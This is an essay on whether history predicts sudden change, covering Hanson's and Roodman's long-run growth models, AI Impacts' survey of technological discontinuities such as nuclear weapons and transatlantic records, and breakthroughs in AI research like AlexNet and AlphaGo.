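A long delay would make sense if science began as a tiny but fast-growing part of the economy. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, by the economist Robin Hanson (1998), models world history on this kind of idea. One growth mode dominates the economy at a time, but a faster mode can exist inside it for a long time before it is large enough to affect total output. Hanson points out that the number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since around 1750, when the world economy took about a century to double. At those rates, journals would multiply a thousandfold in 150 years while the economy would not quite triple. He thinks the growth in journals is weak evidence that networks of specialists sharing knowledge made the industrial mode different.

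His data consist of 54 estimates of world output, going back to two million BC. Most are really population estimates, which economists can convert into output because people lived close to subsistence for most of history. The only two from before 10,000 BC are about ten thousand people in two million BC and about half a million in 750,000 BC.

Hanson first added together four exponential curves, with doubling times of 230,000, 860, 58 and 15 years. The 58-year curve had no obvious interpretation and seemed to be there only to make the change from farming to industry gradual enough. He therefore preferred a version with three curves and an adjustable sharpness for each transition.

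| Mode | Doubling time | When it became dominant | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of animal brains | 34 million years | 550 million BC | |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | about 150 times |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | about 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | about 140 times |

Hanson included brain size, which is not a measure of output, because a human economy could not begin until animals had large enough brains. The 6.3-year doubling time for industry is the pace the economy would reach once the transition was complete. When he wrote, the world economy was doubling about every 15 years.

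He then considered what would happen if another mode arrived with a speed-up similar to one of the previous three. Dividing 6.3 years by those speed-ups gives a doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. To estimate the date, he assumed each mode lasts for a similar number of doublings. World output had already doubled more times under industry than under hunting or farming, so by that count the next mode should have arrived in 1976 or 1996. Counting the doublings of the industrial part alone gives 2067, 2075 or 2120.

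### Smooth transitions and fast ones

In the three-curve model, an old mode producing x and a new one producing y combine to give total output of

(xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a)

The growth rate of the total is then an average of the two modes' growth rates, in which the new mode has a weight of

yᵃ / (xᵃ + yᵃ)

If a is large, this weight goes from near 0 to near 1 soon after the new mode overtakes the old one, so the transition is sharp. If a is small, the weight changes slowly even when one mode is growing much faster than the other. The best-fit value of a was 2.4 for the arrival of farming and 0.094 for industry. Hanson thinks farming replaced hunting because they competed for the same land and labour. Industry and farming helped each other, since better farming freed workers for factories and industrial technology often improved farms.

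These numbers give the length of each transition. For the new mode's weight to rise from 10% to 90%, y must grow relative to x by a factor of 81^(1/a). For farming, that factor is about 6, which takes around 2,400 years, or fewer than three doublings at farming's pace. For industry, it is about 2 × 10²⁰, which takes around 430 years, or 68 doublings at industry's full pace. The industrial transition was shorter in years but much smoother relative to the new mode's speed. If it had been as sharp as the farming transition, it would have taken about 17 years.

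Even a transition this smooth might give little warning next time. If a growth mode in which the economy doubled every 2.3 weeks needed the same 68 doublings, the transition would take about three years. Hanson simulated a case like this in which growth was less than 0.4% faster than usual in 2040 and 6% faster in 2041. By 2047, the economy would have grown by a larger factor than it had from two million BC until 2040.

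### A single accelerating curve

The main rival view is that growth has been accelerating all along, and that the agricultural and industrial revolutions were just bumps on one curve. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* notes that past growth rates rose roughly in proportion to the size of the world economy. More generally, one can write

growth rate = c × yᴮ

where y is world output and c is a constant. If B is zero, growth is exponential. If B is positive, each doubling takes less time than the one before. The usual explanation is that a larger population has more ideas, everyone can use the same idea at once, and the extra output supports a still larger population.

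David Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, estimated B at 0.55 from data since 10,000 BC. At that value, each doubling takes about 68% as long as the last. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, so the next doublings would take about 13 years, then 9, then 6. The times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would occur before about 2060. Roodman's full model includes random shocks, such as an epidemic that delays an invention by centuries, and its median date for infinite output is 2047.

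Infinite output is physically impossible, and Roodman does not expect it. He thinks the result may mean that output could still increase enormously, most plausibly because of AI, or that the world economy is less stable than it seems and could collapse. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar curve to world population and calculated that it would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Their forecast became a well-known warning against taking such curves literally.

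Hanson found that his growth modes fitted the data with an average error of under 2%, compared with 10% for a simple accelerating curve. But his model has more adjustable parameters, which should improve the fit whether or not the modes are real. Roodman's curve also fits fairly well once he allows for random shocks, since most observations fall near the middle of the range it predicts.

Another acceleration would require something as new as farming or industry if growth comes in modes, but would only continue the trend if growth has always accelerated. Holden Karnofsky argues in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* that both models point to explosive growth within the next century or so, which would make the choice between them less important for forecasting. Roodman adds that a series of ever faster modes would itself lead to infinite output in a finite time.

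### How much the early data can show

More seriously, both models depend on early figures that may be close to worthless. Ben Garfinkel, in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), traced one widely used set of population estimates, covering 10,000 BC to 400 BC, to what seems to be a single speculative paragraph in an older book. Guinnane, in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, examined the atlas that most economists rely on and concluded that for most countries its figures before 1500 are "little more than guesses".

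Small errors in population estimates matter because growth was so slow. If a population was 200 million in the year 1 and 400 million in 1500, it doubled in about 1,500 years. If the first figure should have been 300 million, the doubling time was about 3,600 years, and an apparent acceleration since prehistory could disappear.

Garfinkel concluded that growth clearly sped up in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but that there is almost no evidence this was part of a much older trend, and a one-off transition fits the data at least as well. Paul Christiano replied that he also distrusts the figures between 1 and 1500, but that discarding them mostly leaves people with whatever they believed beforehand. He considers continuous acceleration the simpler hypothesis, and says it fits the more reliable data since 1500 well, while three steady exponentials fit that data badly.

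The English estimates do not settle whether growth accelerated gradually or shifted between distinct modes. Hanson's farming mode implies that output grew by about 0.8% a decade, which in a Malthusian economy would require productivity growth of about 0.5%. Bouscasse and colleagues calculate that the population figures used to support gradual acceleration imply productivity growth of about 0.4% a decade between 1200 and 1500. Their own estimate for England before 1600 ranges from −1% to 1% a decade, which includes both figures. The later rise in productivity growth from 0% to 2% and then 5% a decade could be a gradual acceleration or a single transition lasting more than two centuries.

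Archaeology gives some reason to doubt that hunting and farming were steady growth modes. *The Neolithic Demographic Transition in Europe* used the proportion of young skeletons in cemeteries as a sign of population growth. It found about 720 years of growth after farming arrived, followed by nearly a thousand years of relative stability. That looks more like a one-time gain in how many people the land could feed than a lasting change in the growth rate. According to *A model of long-term population growth*, long periods of roughly exponential growth occurred on nearly every continent however people got their food, with declines and plateaus in between. But Tallavaara and Jørgensen (2020) showed in *Why are population growth rate estimates of past and present hunter–gatherers so different?* that archaeological evidence is too coarse to reveal the growth rates that anthropologists observe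 among recent hunter-gatherers. A doubling time of 224,000 years could be the average of many booms and collapses.

Even with perfect data, Hanson's forecast would rest on only three speed-ups, one of which is the step from animal brains to human hunting. Karnofsky sees no strong reason why growth modes should follow a regular pattern, and considers the extrapolation reasonable only as a best guess. The narrow range of "1.3 to 2.3 weeks" for the next doubling time also depends on which version of the model is used. The four-curve version fits almost as well with the same number of parameters, and its next doubling time ranges from about two and a half weeks to four years. Hanson gave a range of one month to four years when he first announced the idea in *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998). In the abstract of his later version, he claims only that history "weakly suggests" a doubling time of days.

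Growth since 2000 has been slower than any of these models suggests. Hanson's preferred curve implies that world output would grow about 2.7-fold between 2000 and 2019, and his four-curve version about 2.4-fold. Roodman reported for Open Philanthropy that output only doubled, to $74 trillion. Nineteen years is a short test for a model that covers two million years, but the shortfall is some evidence against acceleration.

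The next few years will be a better test of the accelerating curve. With B at 0.55, output would have to double again by about 2032, which requires average growth of around 5.5% a year from 2019, compared with 3.7% over the previous 19 years. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), the economist Charles Jones expects AI capabilities to keep improving very quickly but to add only modestly to total growth in the medium term. If he is right, output will probably fall well below the curve. That would not rule out a new growth mode, because in Hanson's model a sector can grow quickly for a long time before it is large enough to affect the total.

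## Sudden jumps in later technologies

World output combines so many activities that a jump in one technology would hardly show in it. Such jumps are easier to see in records for single technologies, such as the fastest crossing of the Atlantic or the most powerful explosive. Many of these records are also far more reliable than estimates of ancient populations. AI Impacts spent about five years examining several dozen of them, hoping to learn how likely a jump in AI might be.

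### How the survey chose its cases

AI Impacts first collected around ninety suggestions of technologies that might have advanced abruptly. Many came from readers, friends and questions posted on Facebook and Quora, and some from searching Google Images for steep graphs. Hsu reported that the project also offered rewards of $50 to $500 for strong examples. The researchers then looked for data. If someone had told them that fishing hooks became much stronger in 1997, they might have looked up the strength of hooks, annual spending on them, or how many fish one hook could catch. Their choice of measure depended heavily on which records they could find.

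This produced 38 trends in 21 areas. The researchers found the following discontinuities in them, and judged some to be robust:

| | At least 10 years | At least 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| Discontinuities | 88 | 39 |
| Trends with at least one | 20 of 38 | 15 of 38 |
| Robust discontinuities | 20 | 14 |
| Trends with at least one robust discontinuity | 16 of 38 | 12 of 38 |

The 88 discontinuities came from 63 events, since one event can cause discontinuities in several trends. Only ten of those events caused a robust discontinuity of at least a century. The average trend had about a 0.1% chance per year of a large robust discontinuity, and these discontinuities accounted for about 14% of all progress.

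About a third of the trends studied made a large, clear jump, but the share among all technologies is probably lower, because people suggested these cases for looking abrupt. Suppose there were 1,000 trends and only 50 contained such a jump. If people suggested 12 of those 50 and 26 of the other 950, the sample would show jumps in 12 of 38 trends, or 32%, when the true rate was 5%. AI Impacts therefore treats its figures as a loose upper bound. The figures could also be too low in one respect, since the researchers examined only a short period of some trends and may have missed jumps outside it. Around fifty suggested cases remained unfinished, according to AI Impacts' *Incomplete case studies of discontinuous progress* (2020). One was the Haber process for making ammonia, which the project had ruled out as a jump and then reopened because of a problem with the data.

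A technology's fame was a poor guide to whether it had jumped. Penicillin caused no discontinuity in American deaths from syphilis, which fell fastest slightly before the drug could have been in wide use. Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793 was perhaps 10 to 25 years ahead of its trend, but the data are poor, and American cotton production was growing about as quickly before it as after. Still, Grace (2020) wrote in *Discontinuous progress in history* that the survey had made her think large jumps were more common than she had believed, partly because the researchers found many where they weren't looking for them.

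These are the ten events that caused large robust discontinuities:

| Event | Date | Measure | Years of progress at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | about 2650 BC | Tallest structure | over 1,000 |
| First transatlantic telegraph | 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| *Great Eastern* | 1858 | Largest ship | about 400 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph | 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
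| Paris Gun | 1918 | Greatest altitude | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of passengers | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Longest bridge span | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Explosive energy per weight | about 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile | 1957 | Speed of a weapon crossing the Atlantic | about 500 |
| YBCO, a superconductor | 1987 | Warmest superconducting temperature | 140 |

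Five of the ten jumps involve either Atlantic crossings or the ship Brunel built for ocean travel, so the group is less varied than it first appears. But the jumps have different causes, which affects whether anyone could have predicted them.

### A new source of energy

*The Biggest Technological Leaps* (Grace, 2015) illustrates a sudden jump with explosives. The same weight of explosive could blow up one tree stump in the year 800, just over three in the 1930s, and about nine thousand a decade later. The effectiveness of explosives had doubled less than twice in 1,100 years, so each doubling took more than 550 years. It then doubled more than eleven times at once, which would have taken over 6,000 years at the old pace.

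AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* gives a later estimate of about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. The number depends on the assumed trend. A linear trend would give millions of years, because explosives had improved so little in absolute terms. Dropping early gunpowder from the data still gives over 3,000 years, so it seems safe to conclude that the jump was enormous.

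People often attribute the jump in explosive power from nuclear weapons to the chain reaction, in which each splitting atom sets off others once enough material is in one place. AI Impacts argues that the difference between chemical and nuclear energy was the more important cause. Chemical explosives rearrange the electrons around atoms, while nuclear weapons release energy from the nucleus, which stores far more. Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, points out that some comparisons between nuclear weapons and AI are instead about how quickly a single pile of uranium goes from almost inert to extremely reactive. One could believe that an AI system might improve itself in a similar runaway process without expecting the underlying technology to jump by the equivalent of 7,000 years of earlier progress, or vice versa.

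The jump was also large because people understood the possibility so late. According to AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, even physicists generally did not think nuclear weapons were possible until a few years before the first bombs. By the time governments took the idea seriously, it seemed worth a large share of national income, and the United States spent about $23 billion in 2018 dollars on the Manhattan Project. If scientists had recognised the possibility decades earlier, weaker and cheaper devices might have come first.

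Extrapolating from earlier explosives would have given no warning of nuclear weapons. In a discussion of another AI Impacts post, one commenter argued that forecasters should have looked at physics instead, because they could calculate how much energy fission can release from the measured masses of uranium and the atoms it splits into. This is a good reply to anyone who relies only on trends, but the calculation would have helped only people who knew which measurements mattered. AI forecasters have no equally clear physical quantity to use.

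Nuclear weapons probably brought no jump in cost-effectiveness in 1945. AI Impacts estimates, in 2014 dollars, that TNT cost about $10,400 per ton, while producing one more early plutonium bomb cost about $16,800 for each ton of TNT it could replace. Including development costs raises the second figure to about $111,000. The estimates are rough, and the TNT price leaves out the rest of a conventional bomb. *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* estimates that wartime nuclear bombs cost about as much per death as firebombing, even including their development, and were about ten times cheaper by 1950. The world therefore had perhaps five years to adjust to the change in cost, although the damage one aircraft could do increased immediately.

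### Thresholds that could have been foreseen

In 1903, the Wright brothers' aeroplane had a top speed of about 30 miles per hour. By 1909, the fastest ocean liners averaged about that speed across the Atlantic. If the Wrights' aeroplane could have flown that far, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships, too little to count as a discontinuity. But early aeroplanes flew only hundreds of feet, and a non-stop Atlantic crossing was about 1,600 miles. Aeroplanes had become much faster by 1919, when John Alcock and Arthur Brown made the first non-stop crossing in about 16 hours, at roughly four times the speed of the best liner.

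Grace concludes that the transatlantic speed record jumped because aeroplanes had been getting gradually faster for years but had lacked the range to cross the ocean. The same thing could happen with any technology that has to be good enough in one respect before people can use its other advantages. Someone who followed the range and speed of aircraft as well as the speed of liners could have predicted the 1919 jump reasonably well, though it would have astonished anyone who watched only liners.

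The first intercontinental missile, the Soviet R-7, is an even clearer case. A ballistic missile has no power for most of its flight, so like a thrown stone it must start fast in order to go far. If one ignores air resistance and the curvature of the Earth, the least powerful missile that can reach a distance R has an average speed over the ground of

speed = √(gR / 2)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. For 1,600 miles, or about 2,575 kilometres, this comes to around 3,550 metres per second, or 6,900 knots. A slower missile of this kind would fall into the sea. The previous record in AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* was 288 knots, set by an aeroplane in 1945. So unless aeroplanes became more than twenty times faster first, the first missile to cross the Atlantic was bound to break the record by a huge margin. The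 R-7 managed about 10,000 knots in 1957. Anyone comparing the progress of rockets and aeroplanes in the early 1950s could have predicted a jump, though perhaps not its date.

The telegraph cables seem to fit this pattern too. Telegraphs already worked on land, but a message could not beat a ship to America until a cable ran the whole way. The timing depended heavily on persistence. The first cable worked for about a month in 1858, and the second did not open until 1866, mainly because the public had lost confidence and Cyrus Field, who led the efforts, struggled to raise money. Grace thinks Field may have brought fast transatlantic communication forward by years but had little effect on the size of the jump.

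In all these cases, a fast-improving technology overtook one that was improving more slowly. Grace found a similar pattern in altitude records, where some of the later records were less surprising against the trend for rockets alone than against the trend for all flying objects. A forecaster can guard against such surprises by following promising technologies before they hold the record. This is difficult because there are usually many of them, and most never overtake anything.

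### Unusual ambition

Some records jumped without any new scientific principle or hidden trend. According to Grace's data, the world's tallest structures took seven thousand years to grow from 5 to 13 metres. Then the Egyptians built the 62.5-metre Pyramid of Djoser and four more record-breaking pyramids within about a century, the last 146.5 metres tall. No one built anything taller until Lincoln Cathedral in 1311, nearly 4,000 years later. Nothing was more than 20% taller than that last pyramid until the Eiffel Tower in 1889.

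This long pause distorts later measurements. AI Impacts puts the Eiffel Tower about 10,000 years ahead of the trend in the tallest structures ever built, but only 54 years ahead of the trend in the tallest structures still standing. The first number is so large mostly because the record had risen so little since the pyramids, much as Tycho's discontinuity measured thousands of years because of the stagnation before him.

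Something similar happened with the *Great Eastern*. Its engineer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, designed it to carry passengers to the Far East, but there was never enough demand for such a large ship. Its holds were apparently never full, it lost money for years, and its owners sold it in 1864 for laying cables. By many measures, nobody built a larger ship for forty years. Nuño Sempere's *Discontinuous Progress* separately estimated the discontinuity at about 40 years by length, compared with AI Impacts' 400 by weight. If ships kept the same proportions and grew exponentially, length and weight should give the same answer, so the difference probably comes from the older ships each study used for comparison.

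The Paris Gun of 1918 also owed more to an unusual goal than to a breakthrough. Germany used it to shell Paris from 75 miles away. Its shells rose about 25 miles, while the previous record that AI Impacts could find was about one mile. The gun was inaccurate, fired small shells and wore out its barrels, but its purpose was to frighten Parisians. Armies may have had the ability to build such a gun for some time but no reason to. The George Washington Bridge, which connects New York with New Jersey, seems to be a mixed case. It became the world's busiest road bridge, so an exceptionally long span was worth paying for, but its designer also relied on a new theory that allowed a much thinner deck.

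Jumps like these are hard to predict from technical trends because they happen when someone decides to pay for them. They can also be a poor guide to what will follow. Neither the pyramids nor the *Great Eastern* began a lasting period of faster growth in size, and measurements of star positions stopped improving for over a century after two rulers paid for better observatories.

### A new class of material

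Superconductors are materials that carry electricity with no resistance when they are cold enough. Physicists discovered the first in 1911, when mercury lost its resistance at 4.2 kelvin, or about −269°C. For decades, they found materials that worked at slightly higher temperatures. The leading theory, published in 1957, seemed to rule out anything above about 30 kelvin. Then in 1986 researchers found a ceramic that superconducted at 35 kelvin, and others began testing similar compounds. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* records four discontinuities:

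| Year | Material | Temperature in kelvin | Discontinuity in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1941 | Niobium nitride | 16 | 14 |
| 1986 | Lanthanum barium copper oxide | 35 | 26 |
| 1987 | Yttrium barium copper oxide (YBCO) | 93 | 140 |
| 1987 | A bismuth-based copper oxide | 105 | 10 |

The record temperature for superconductivity had been rising by 0.41 kelvin a year, so the one-year jump from 35 to 93 kelvin equalled about 141 years of progress at that rate. The jump came with the second ceramic superconductor. The first had passed the supposed temperature limit in 1986, so a physicist who noticed that a new kind of material had done this would have had some warning of the jump, but very little time to act on it.

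AI Impacts also reports that the rate of progress rose from 0.41 to 5.7 kelvin a year. The later figure, which covers the period up to 2015, depends on which materials one includes, because the data contain a hydrogen sulphide superconductor that works only under enormous pressure. At normal pressure, the record reached 133 kelvin in 1993 and stayed there until researchers in Texas reached 151 kelvin, as Sabine's Newsletter reported in 2026. So the record at normal pressure rose by about 14 kelvin a year for seven years and then by about 0.5 a year for the next 33, close to its pace before the discovery. On this measure, progress after the discovery looks more like a rapid burst than a lasting change of rate.

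Other accelerations lasted much longer. The intensity of the brightest artificial lights grew by about half a percent a year before the early 1940s and by an average of 90% a year over the following 65 years. Grace counted 15 trends whose rate of progress changed sharply at least once, and in 14 of them at least one of those changes coincided with a discontinuity. She called this a quick observation that needed checking. It suggests that people who see a jump should prepare for more fast progress, although none followed the jumps in ships and pyramids.

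Nuclear weapons and superconductors might also suggest that discoveries in basic science tend to cause jumps, but Grace was unsure. One list she consulted contained about 70 twentieth-century discoveries of similar importance, and probably far fewer than 70 immediately gave people a new capability.

### Features and overall performance

AI Impacts sorted its 38 trends by what they measured. A "feature" is something desirable that is only part of the goal, like the size of a ship. A "performance" measure is closer to the activity's purpose, such as how much cotton one worker can clean in a day. The survey also separated products from technical quantities like the energy of a particle accelerator.

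| Kind of measure | Trends | With a discontinuity of at least 10 years | With one of at least 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product features | 16 | 13 | 11 |
| Technical features | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| Product performance | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| All others | 8 | 1 | 1 |

One explanation is that people work hardest on what matters most to them. If thousands of engineers are trying to make a product better value, they will probably find many small improvements and leave few large ones for any one inventor to find. Nobody works as hard on a feature like height, so it can stay the same until someone has a reason to change it. Explosives fit this account, since their energy per weight jumped but their cost did not.

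Atlantic crossings give some further support to the idea that sudden jumps are less common when more people are trying to improve a technology. AI Impacts found only one discontinuity in passenger speed, of 10 years, between 1841 and 1909, when shipping lines competed for the Blue Riband, an unofficial title for the fastest liner. It found five between 1919 and 1974, when aircraft held the record and fewer people seemed to be trying to break it. But aircraft were also a new technology that improved more quickly than ships, so attention may not be the reason for the difference.

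The numbers are too small to be conclusive. If the kind of measure made no difference, a gap at least as wide as 13 of 16 against 2 of 6 would still appear about one time in twenty. The trends are also not independent, since several of the product features are different records for the height of structures. Jumps in performance are also easier to miss, because performance is harder to measure than size. Applying the result to AI would also require deciding what counts as a feature. A score on one benchmark is arguably a feature, while the value of all the work an AI system can do is closer to overall performance. The survey's two AI trends, for chess and image recognition, had no discontinuity of ten years or more.

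### A count that did not start from jumps

Sempere tried to avoid selection bias by starting from a list that other people had made for a different purpose. For *A prior for technological discontinuities*, he took 50 technologies from Wikipedia's histories of technology, read about each one and judged whether it had ever advanced abruptly. He decided that 19 had, 13 might have and 18 probably had not. He called 12 of the discontinuities big, which is 24% of the 50 technologies. In his data (Sempere 2020, *Added techprior database*), the big ones included aviation, aluminium, radar and a method for copying DNA. Photography, telephones and roller coasters were among the technologies that probably had no discontinuity.

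These judgements are much looser than AI Impacts' calculations. The database counts petroleum because its use rose sharply in the 1850s, but that measures how much people used it rather than what it could do. It also counts a type of transistor that, as Sempere acknowledged, was worse than its rivals for its first few years. The list includes perpetual motion machines, on which nobody has made any progress. Sempere guessed that only about a third of the 12 would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which leaves 4 of 50, or 8%.

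Sempere estimated a yearly chance by measuring how long technologies with a big discontinuity had taken to reach their first one, counting from 1750 or from the technology's invention if that was later. Excluding printing, the waits ranged from 13 to 163 years and averaged 88. That suggests about a 1% chance per year for a technology that will have a jump at some point, and about 0.1% per year for one picked at random. The second figure matches AI Impacts' rate, but this may be a coincidence, because AI Impacts chose trends that looked abrupt and followed some of them over thousands of years. For AI, Sempere raised the chance of a large robust discontinuity to about 30%, but said he had no principled way to make the adjustment.

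A commenter familiar with AI Impacts' work checked the overlap between the two studies. AI Impacts had investigated seven of the technologies that Sempere marked as plausible big discontinuities, and had found large robust discontinuities in three. That is reasonably close to Sempere's guess of a third, although seven cases are too few to prove much. The commenter also objected that some of the categories were very broad. "Robotics" contains many technologies, so it could easily include a jump even if jumps are rare in each of them. Sempere divided his list into broad and narrow categories and found big discontinuities in 24% of each, which is some evidence against this objection.

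Another critic rejected the whole exercise, arguing that anyone with enough hindsight and enough measures to choose from can show that almost any development was continuous, because a few specialists saw some number rise for years beforehand. The critic thought it would be more useful to ask whether an advance was sudden for the people it affected. European ships improved gradually, but the Aztecs could not see this happening. Sempere replied that his count included cases like radar, which went through many versions during the Second World War and still improved quickly enough to make German submarines much less effective.

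The critic seems right about warning time, since a smooth public trend helps only those who follow it and know what it means. But the distinction is still useful because if a measure improves steadily and predicts the effects people care about, forecasters can publish it and give others the kind of warning the Aztecs lacked.

Neither count estimates the chance of a jump at a particular moment. If a technology has a 10% chance of jumping at some point in its history, the chance that it jumps just as it reaches a given milestone is much lower, unless something about that milestone makes a jump more likely.

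### Weak first versions and fast improvement

Even a huge discontinuity can have little immediate effect. The first transatlantic telegraph brought a jump in speed equal to 2,085 years of progress, but it soon failed completely. The aeroplane that set the 1919 record, a 351-year jump, crash-landed in Ireland. AI Impacts treats this as a general pattern in its post on how major inventions come about. The first steamship to cross the Atlantic was slower than a fast sailing ship, the first equipment for purifying penicillin made too little to save the first patient, and the first laser was too dim to photograph well enough for publication.

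This is probably because inventors reach a milestone most easily by giving up other capabilities. Alcock and Brown's converted bomber needed enough range to cross an ocean, but it did not have to carry bombs. The jump in a record may therefore come some time before the jump in usefulness, and the interval may give society some warning.

Nuclear weapons are the major exception, since the first ones used in war destroyed cities. A commenter on the post thought physics fully explained this, because a nuclear explosion is either powerful or does not happen. Richard Korzekwa of AI Impacts replied that lasers had a comparable physical advantage over other light sources and still began as a feeble prototype. He attributed the difference to cost, since anyone could build a poor laser and try again, whereas the material for one bomb was so scarce and expensive that the Manhattan Project had to solve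 the practical problems first. By this reasoning, a new AI method would probably appear in a weak form first if it were cheap to try, but might not if it required a single enormous training run.

Once a first version exists, improvement is often fast. Sailing ships took about 300 years to double their speed across the Atlantic, steamships took about 50, and aircraft doubled theirs twice in less than 40. Telecommunications performance, measured as capacity multiplied by distance, doubled every 6 years before optical fibre and every 2 years afterwards. The doubling time for light sources was about 10 years before the laser and averaged six months for more than 15 years after it. A new device usually has many obvious faults to fix, and people learn more about it as they make more copies. These reasons explain a short burst of progress better than decades of faster growth, and progress in computer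 chips did not speed up in this way with each new technology.

Lesser-known advances often end a stagnation, and they make the famous invention that follows a smaller departure from the recent trend. Penicillin, for instance, followed a syphilis drug so effective that people called it a "magic bullet". The explanation may simply be, as AI Impacts suggests, that technology in general was accelerating for most of the past three centuries, so nearly every invention followed a period of unusually fast progress.

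Experts also tended to disagree until the breakthrough came. The engineers of the first Atlantic cable argued about how signals travel through long wires, and their confusion helped destroy it. Few of the researchers racing to build a laser expected the winning design to work. Disagreement about penicillin's properties helped delay the drug by about ten years. So disagreement among AI researchers would be poor evidence that a breakthrough is far away. It would be equally poor evidence that one is near, because experts presumably also disagree in fields where no breakthrough is coming, which a study of successful inventions leaves out.

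## Slow and fast periods in AI research

Neither of the two AI trends in the AI Impacts survey contained a jump equal to ten or more years of progress, yet people who work on AI often describe its history as long winters and sudden breakthroughs. Most of the famous breakthroughs have enough test scores to check whether ability jumped, the rate of progress changed, or the public noticed late.

### What slowed down in the AI winters

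An AI winter is a period when funding and enthusiasm for AI collapse after a boom. Popular histories usually count two. The first supposedly followed a 1973 report in which the mathematician James Lighthill told British funders that AI had achieved little. The second began in the late 1980s with the end of a boom in expert systems, programs that apply specialists' rules of thumb.

The historian Thomas Haigh argues in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* that the AI community grew steadily during the 1970s. Membership of the AI group within the Association for Computing Machinery, a society of computer scientists, rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in 1978, or about 23% a year. The second winter was real and lasted about two decades.

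Even then, some abilities kept improving, such as chess programs, which became stronger throughout the second winter. According to the summary of *Between the Booms*, AI also became more varied, because a loss of faith in the dominant approaches left room for new ideas. Researchers of this period developed convolutional networks, which look for the same small patterns all over an image, and the LSTM, a network that reads text one word at a time and keeps a memory of earlier words. Both became standard tools in the next boom.

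Progress did stall in places. The Entropic Thoughts blog post *What Does an AI Revolution Look Like?* describes "years of nothing" in object detection accuracy before 2012. But AI researchers were still trying to make progress, and some were building parts of the later breakthroughs, whereas hardly anyone tried to improve medieval star catalogues while they stagnated. The AI winters are therefore better evidence about money and prestige than about ability.

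### AlexNet and the switch to deep learning

In the annual ImageNet competition, programs labelled photographs. An answer counted as wrong if the correct label was not among a program's five best guesses. These were the winning error rates:

| Year | Error rate | Fall since the previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% | |
| 2011 | 25.8% | 9% |
| 2012 (AlexNet) | 16.4% | 36% |
| 2013 | 11.7% | 29% |
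| 2014 | 6.7% | 43% |
| 2015 | 3.6% | 46% |

AlexNet was a convolutional network with many layers, trained on graphics chips. With extra training images, its error rate was slightly lower, at 15.3%, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet*. Every other team in 2012 still had an error rate of at least 25%, according to AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition*. The better of two people who tried the task had an error rate of 5.1%.

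The error rate fell by 2.4 percentage points in the year before AlexNet and by 9.4 points the next year, which puts AlexNet about 3 years ahead of the trend on the straight-line formula and about 4 on the exponential one. Neither is close to ten years, but the earlier trend is based on a single year's change. If the 2011 winner had had an error rate of 27.5%, the straight-line formula would have given 15 years.

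Errors fell by a larger percentage in both 2014 and 2015 than in AlexNet's year, so AlexNet mainly began a period of faster progress, which lasted until few errors were left. Researchers also changed their methods quickly. In the object detection results that Entropic Thoughts plotted, only one or two entries used deep learning (networks with many layers) in 2012, and nearly all did a year later. Astronomers took decades to accept Copernicus's theory, which did not make clearly better predictions at first, whereas everyone in an AI competition could see the winning score at once.

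### Chess and Go

Chess programs in general do not seem to have improved abruptly in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, though much of the public concluded that machines had suddenly mastered the game. AI Impacts checked the ratings of the best programs from 1984 to 2018 and found no leap that year. The ratings come from tests on ordinary computers and leave out Deep Blue, which ran on special hardware.

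The rating system helps explain the surprise. If one player's rating is d points higher than another's, the stronger player's expected share of the points is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A lead of 100 Elo points gives an expected score of 64%. That is a small advantage in one game, but it gives a better than 99% chance of winning a match of 100 games without draws. A program that started 100 points behind a fixed opponent and gained a steady 50 points a year would therefore go from almost certain defeat to almost certain victory in four years. People who saw only the match results would think it had improved abruptly.

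Go is a better candidate for a real jump. In 2013, a leading program needed a head start of four stones to beat a professional. AlphaGo, which Google DeepMind built by combining neural networks with a search through possible moves, beat the European champion 5–0 in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, 4–1 in March 2016. Its developers reported that it won 99.8% of its games against other Go programs, which corresponds to a lead of about 1,080 rating points. If earlier programs had been gaining 100 to 200 points a year, this lead was worth roughly five to eleven years of progress. The estimate is crude, partly because AlphaGo also used far more computing power than most rivals. The public noticed the jump within months, but Google DeepMind announced the first match only in late January 2016, which gave outside specialists about six weeks' warning before AlphaGo played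 Lee.

### The transformer and the growth of inputs

The number of AI researchers and the amount of computing power have grown since AlexNet, and algorithms have improved. NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences, received about 1,500 papers in 2012 and more than 21,000 in 2025. Submissions grew by about 23% a year, coincidentally the same rate as the society's membership in the 1970s, although papers are an imperfect measure of the number of researchers. Computing power grew much faster. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the computing power used to train notable models grew 4.1-fold a year.

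Better algorithms let developers reach the same performance with less computing power. An earlier study had estimated this gain at 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.8-fold a year. To find out where the gain came from, Gundlach and colleagues removed improvements from a small language model one at a time and measured how much more computing power it then needed to reach the same accuracy. Most of the improvements saved less than half the computing power. Together with the change of architecture, the improvements made training 7.9 times as efficient, compared with the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying the separate gains.

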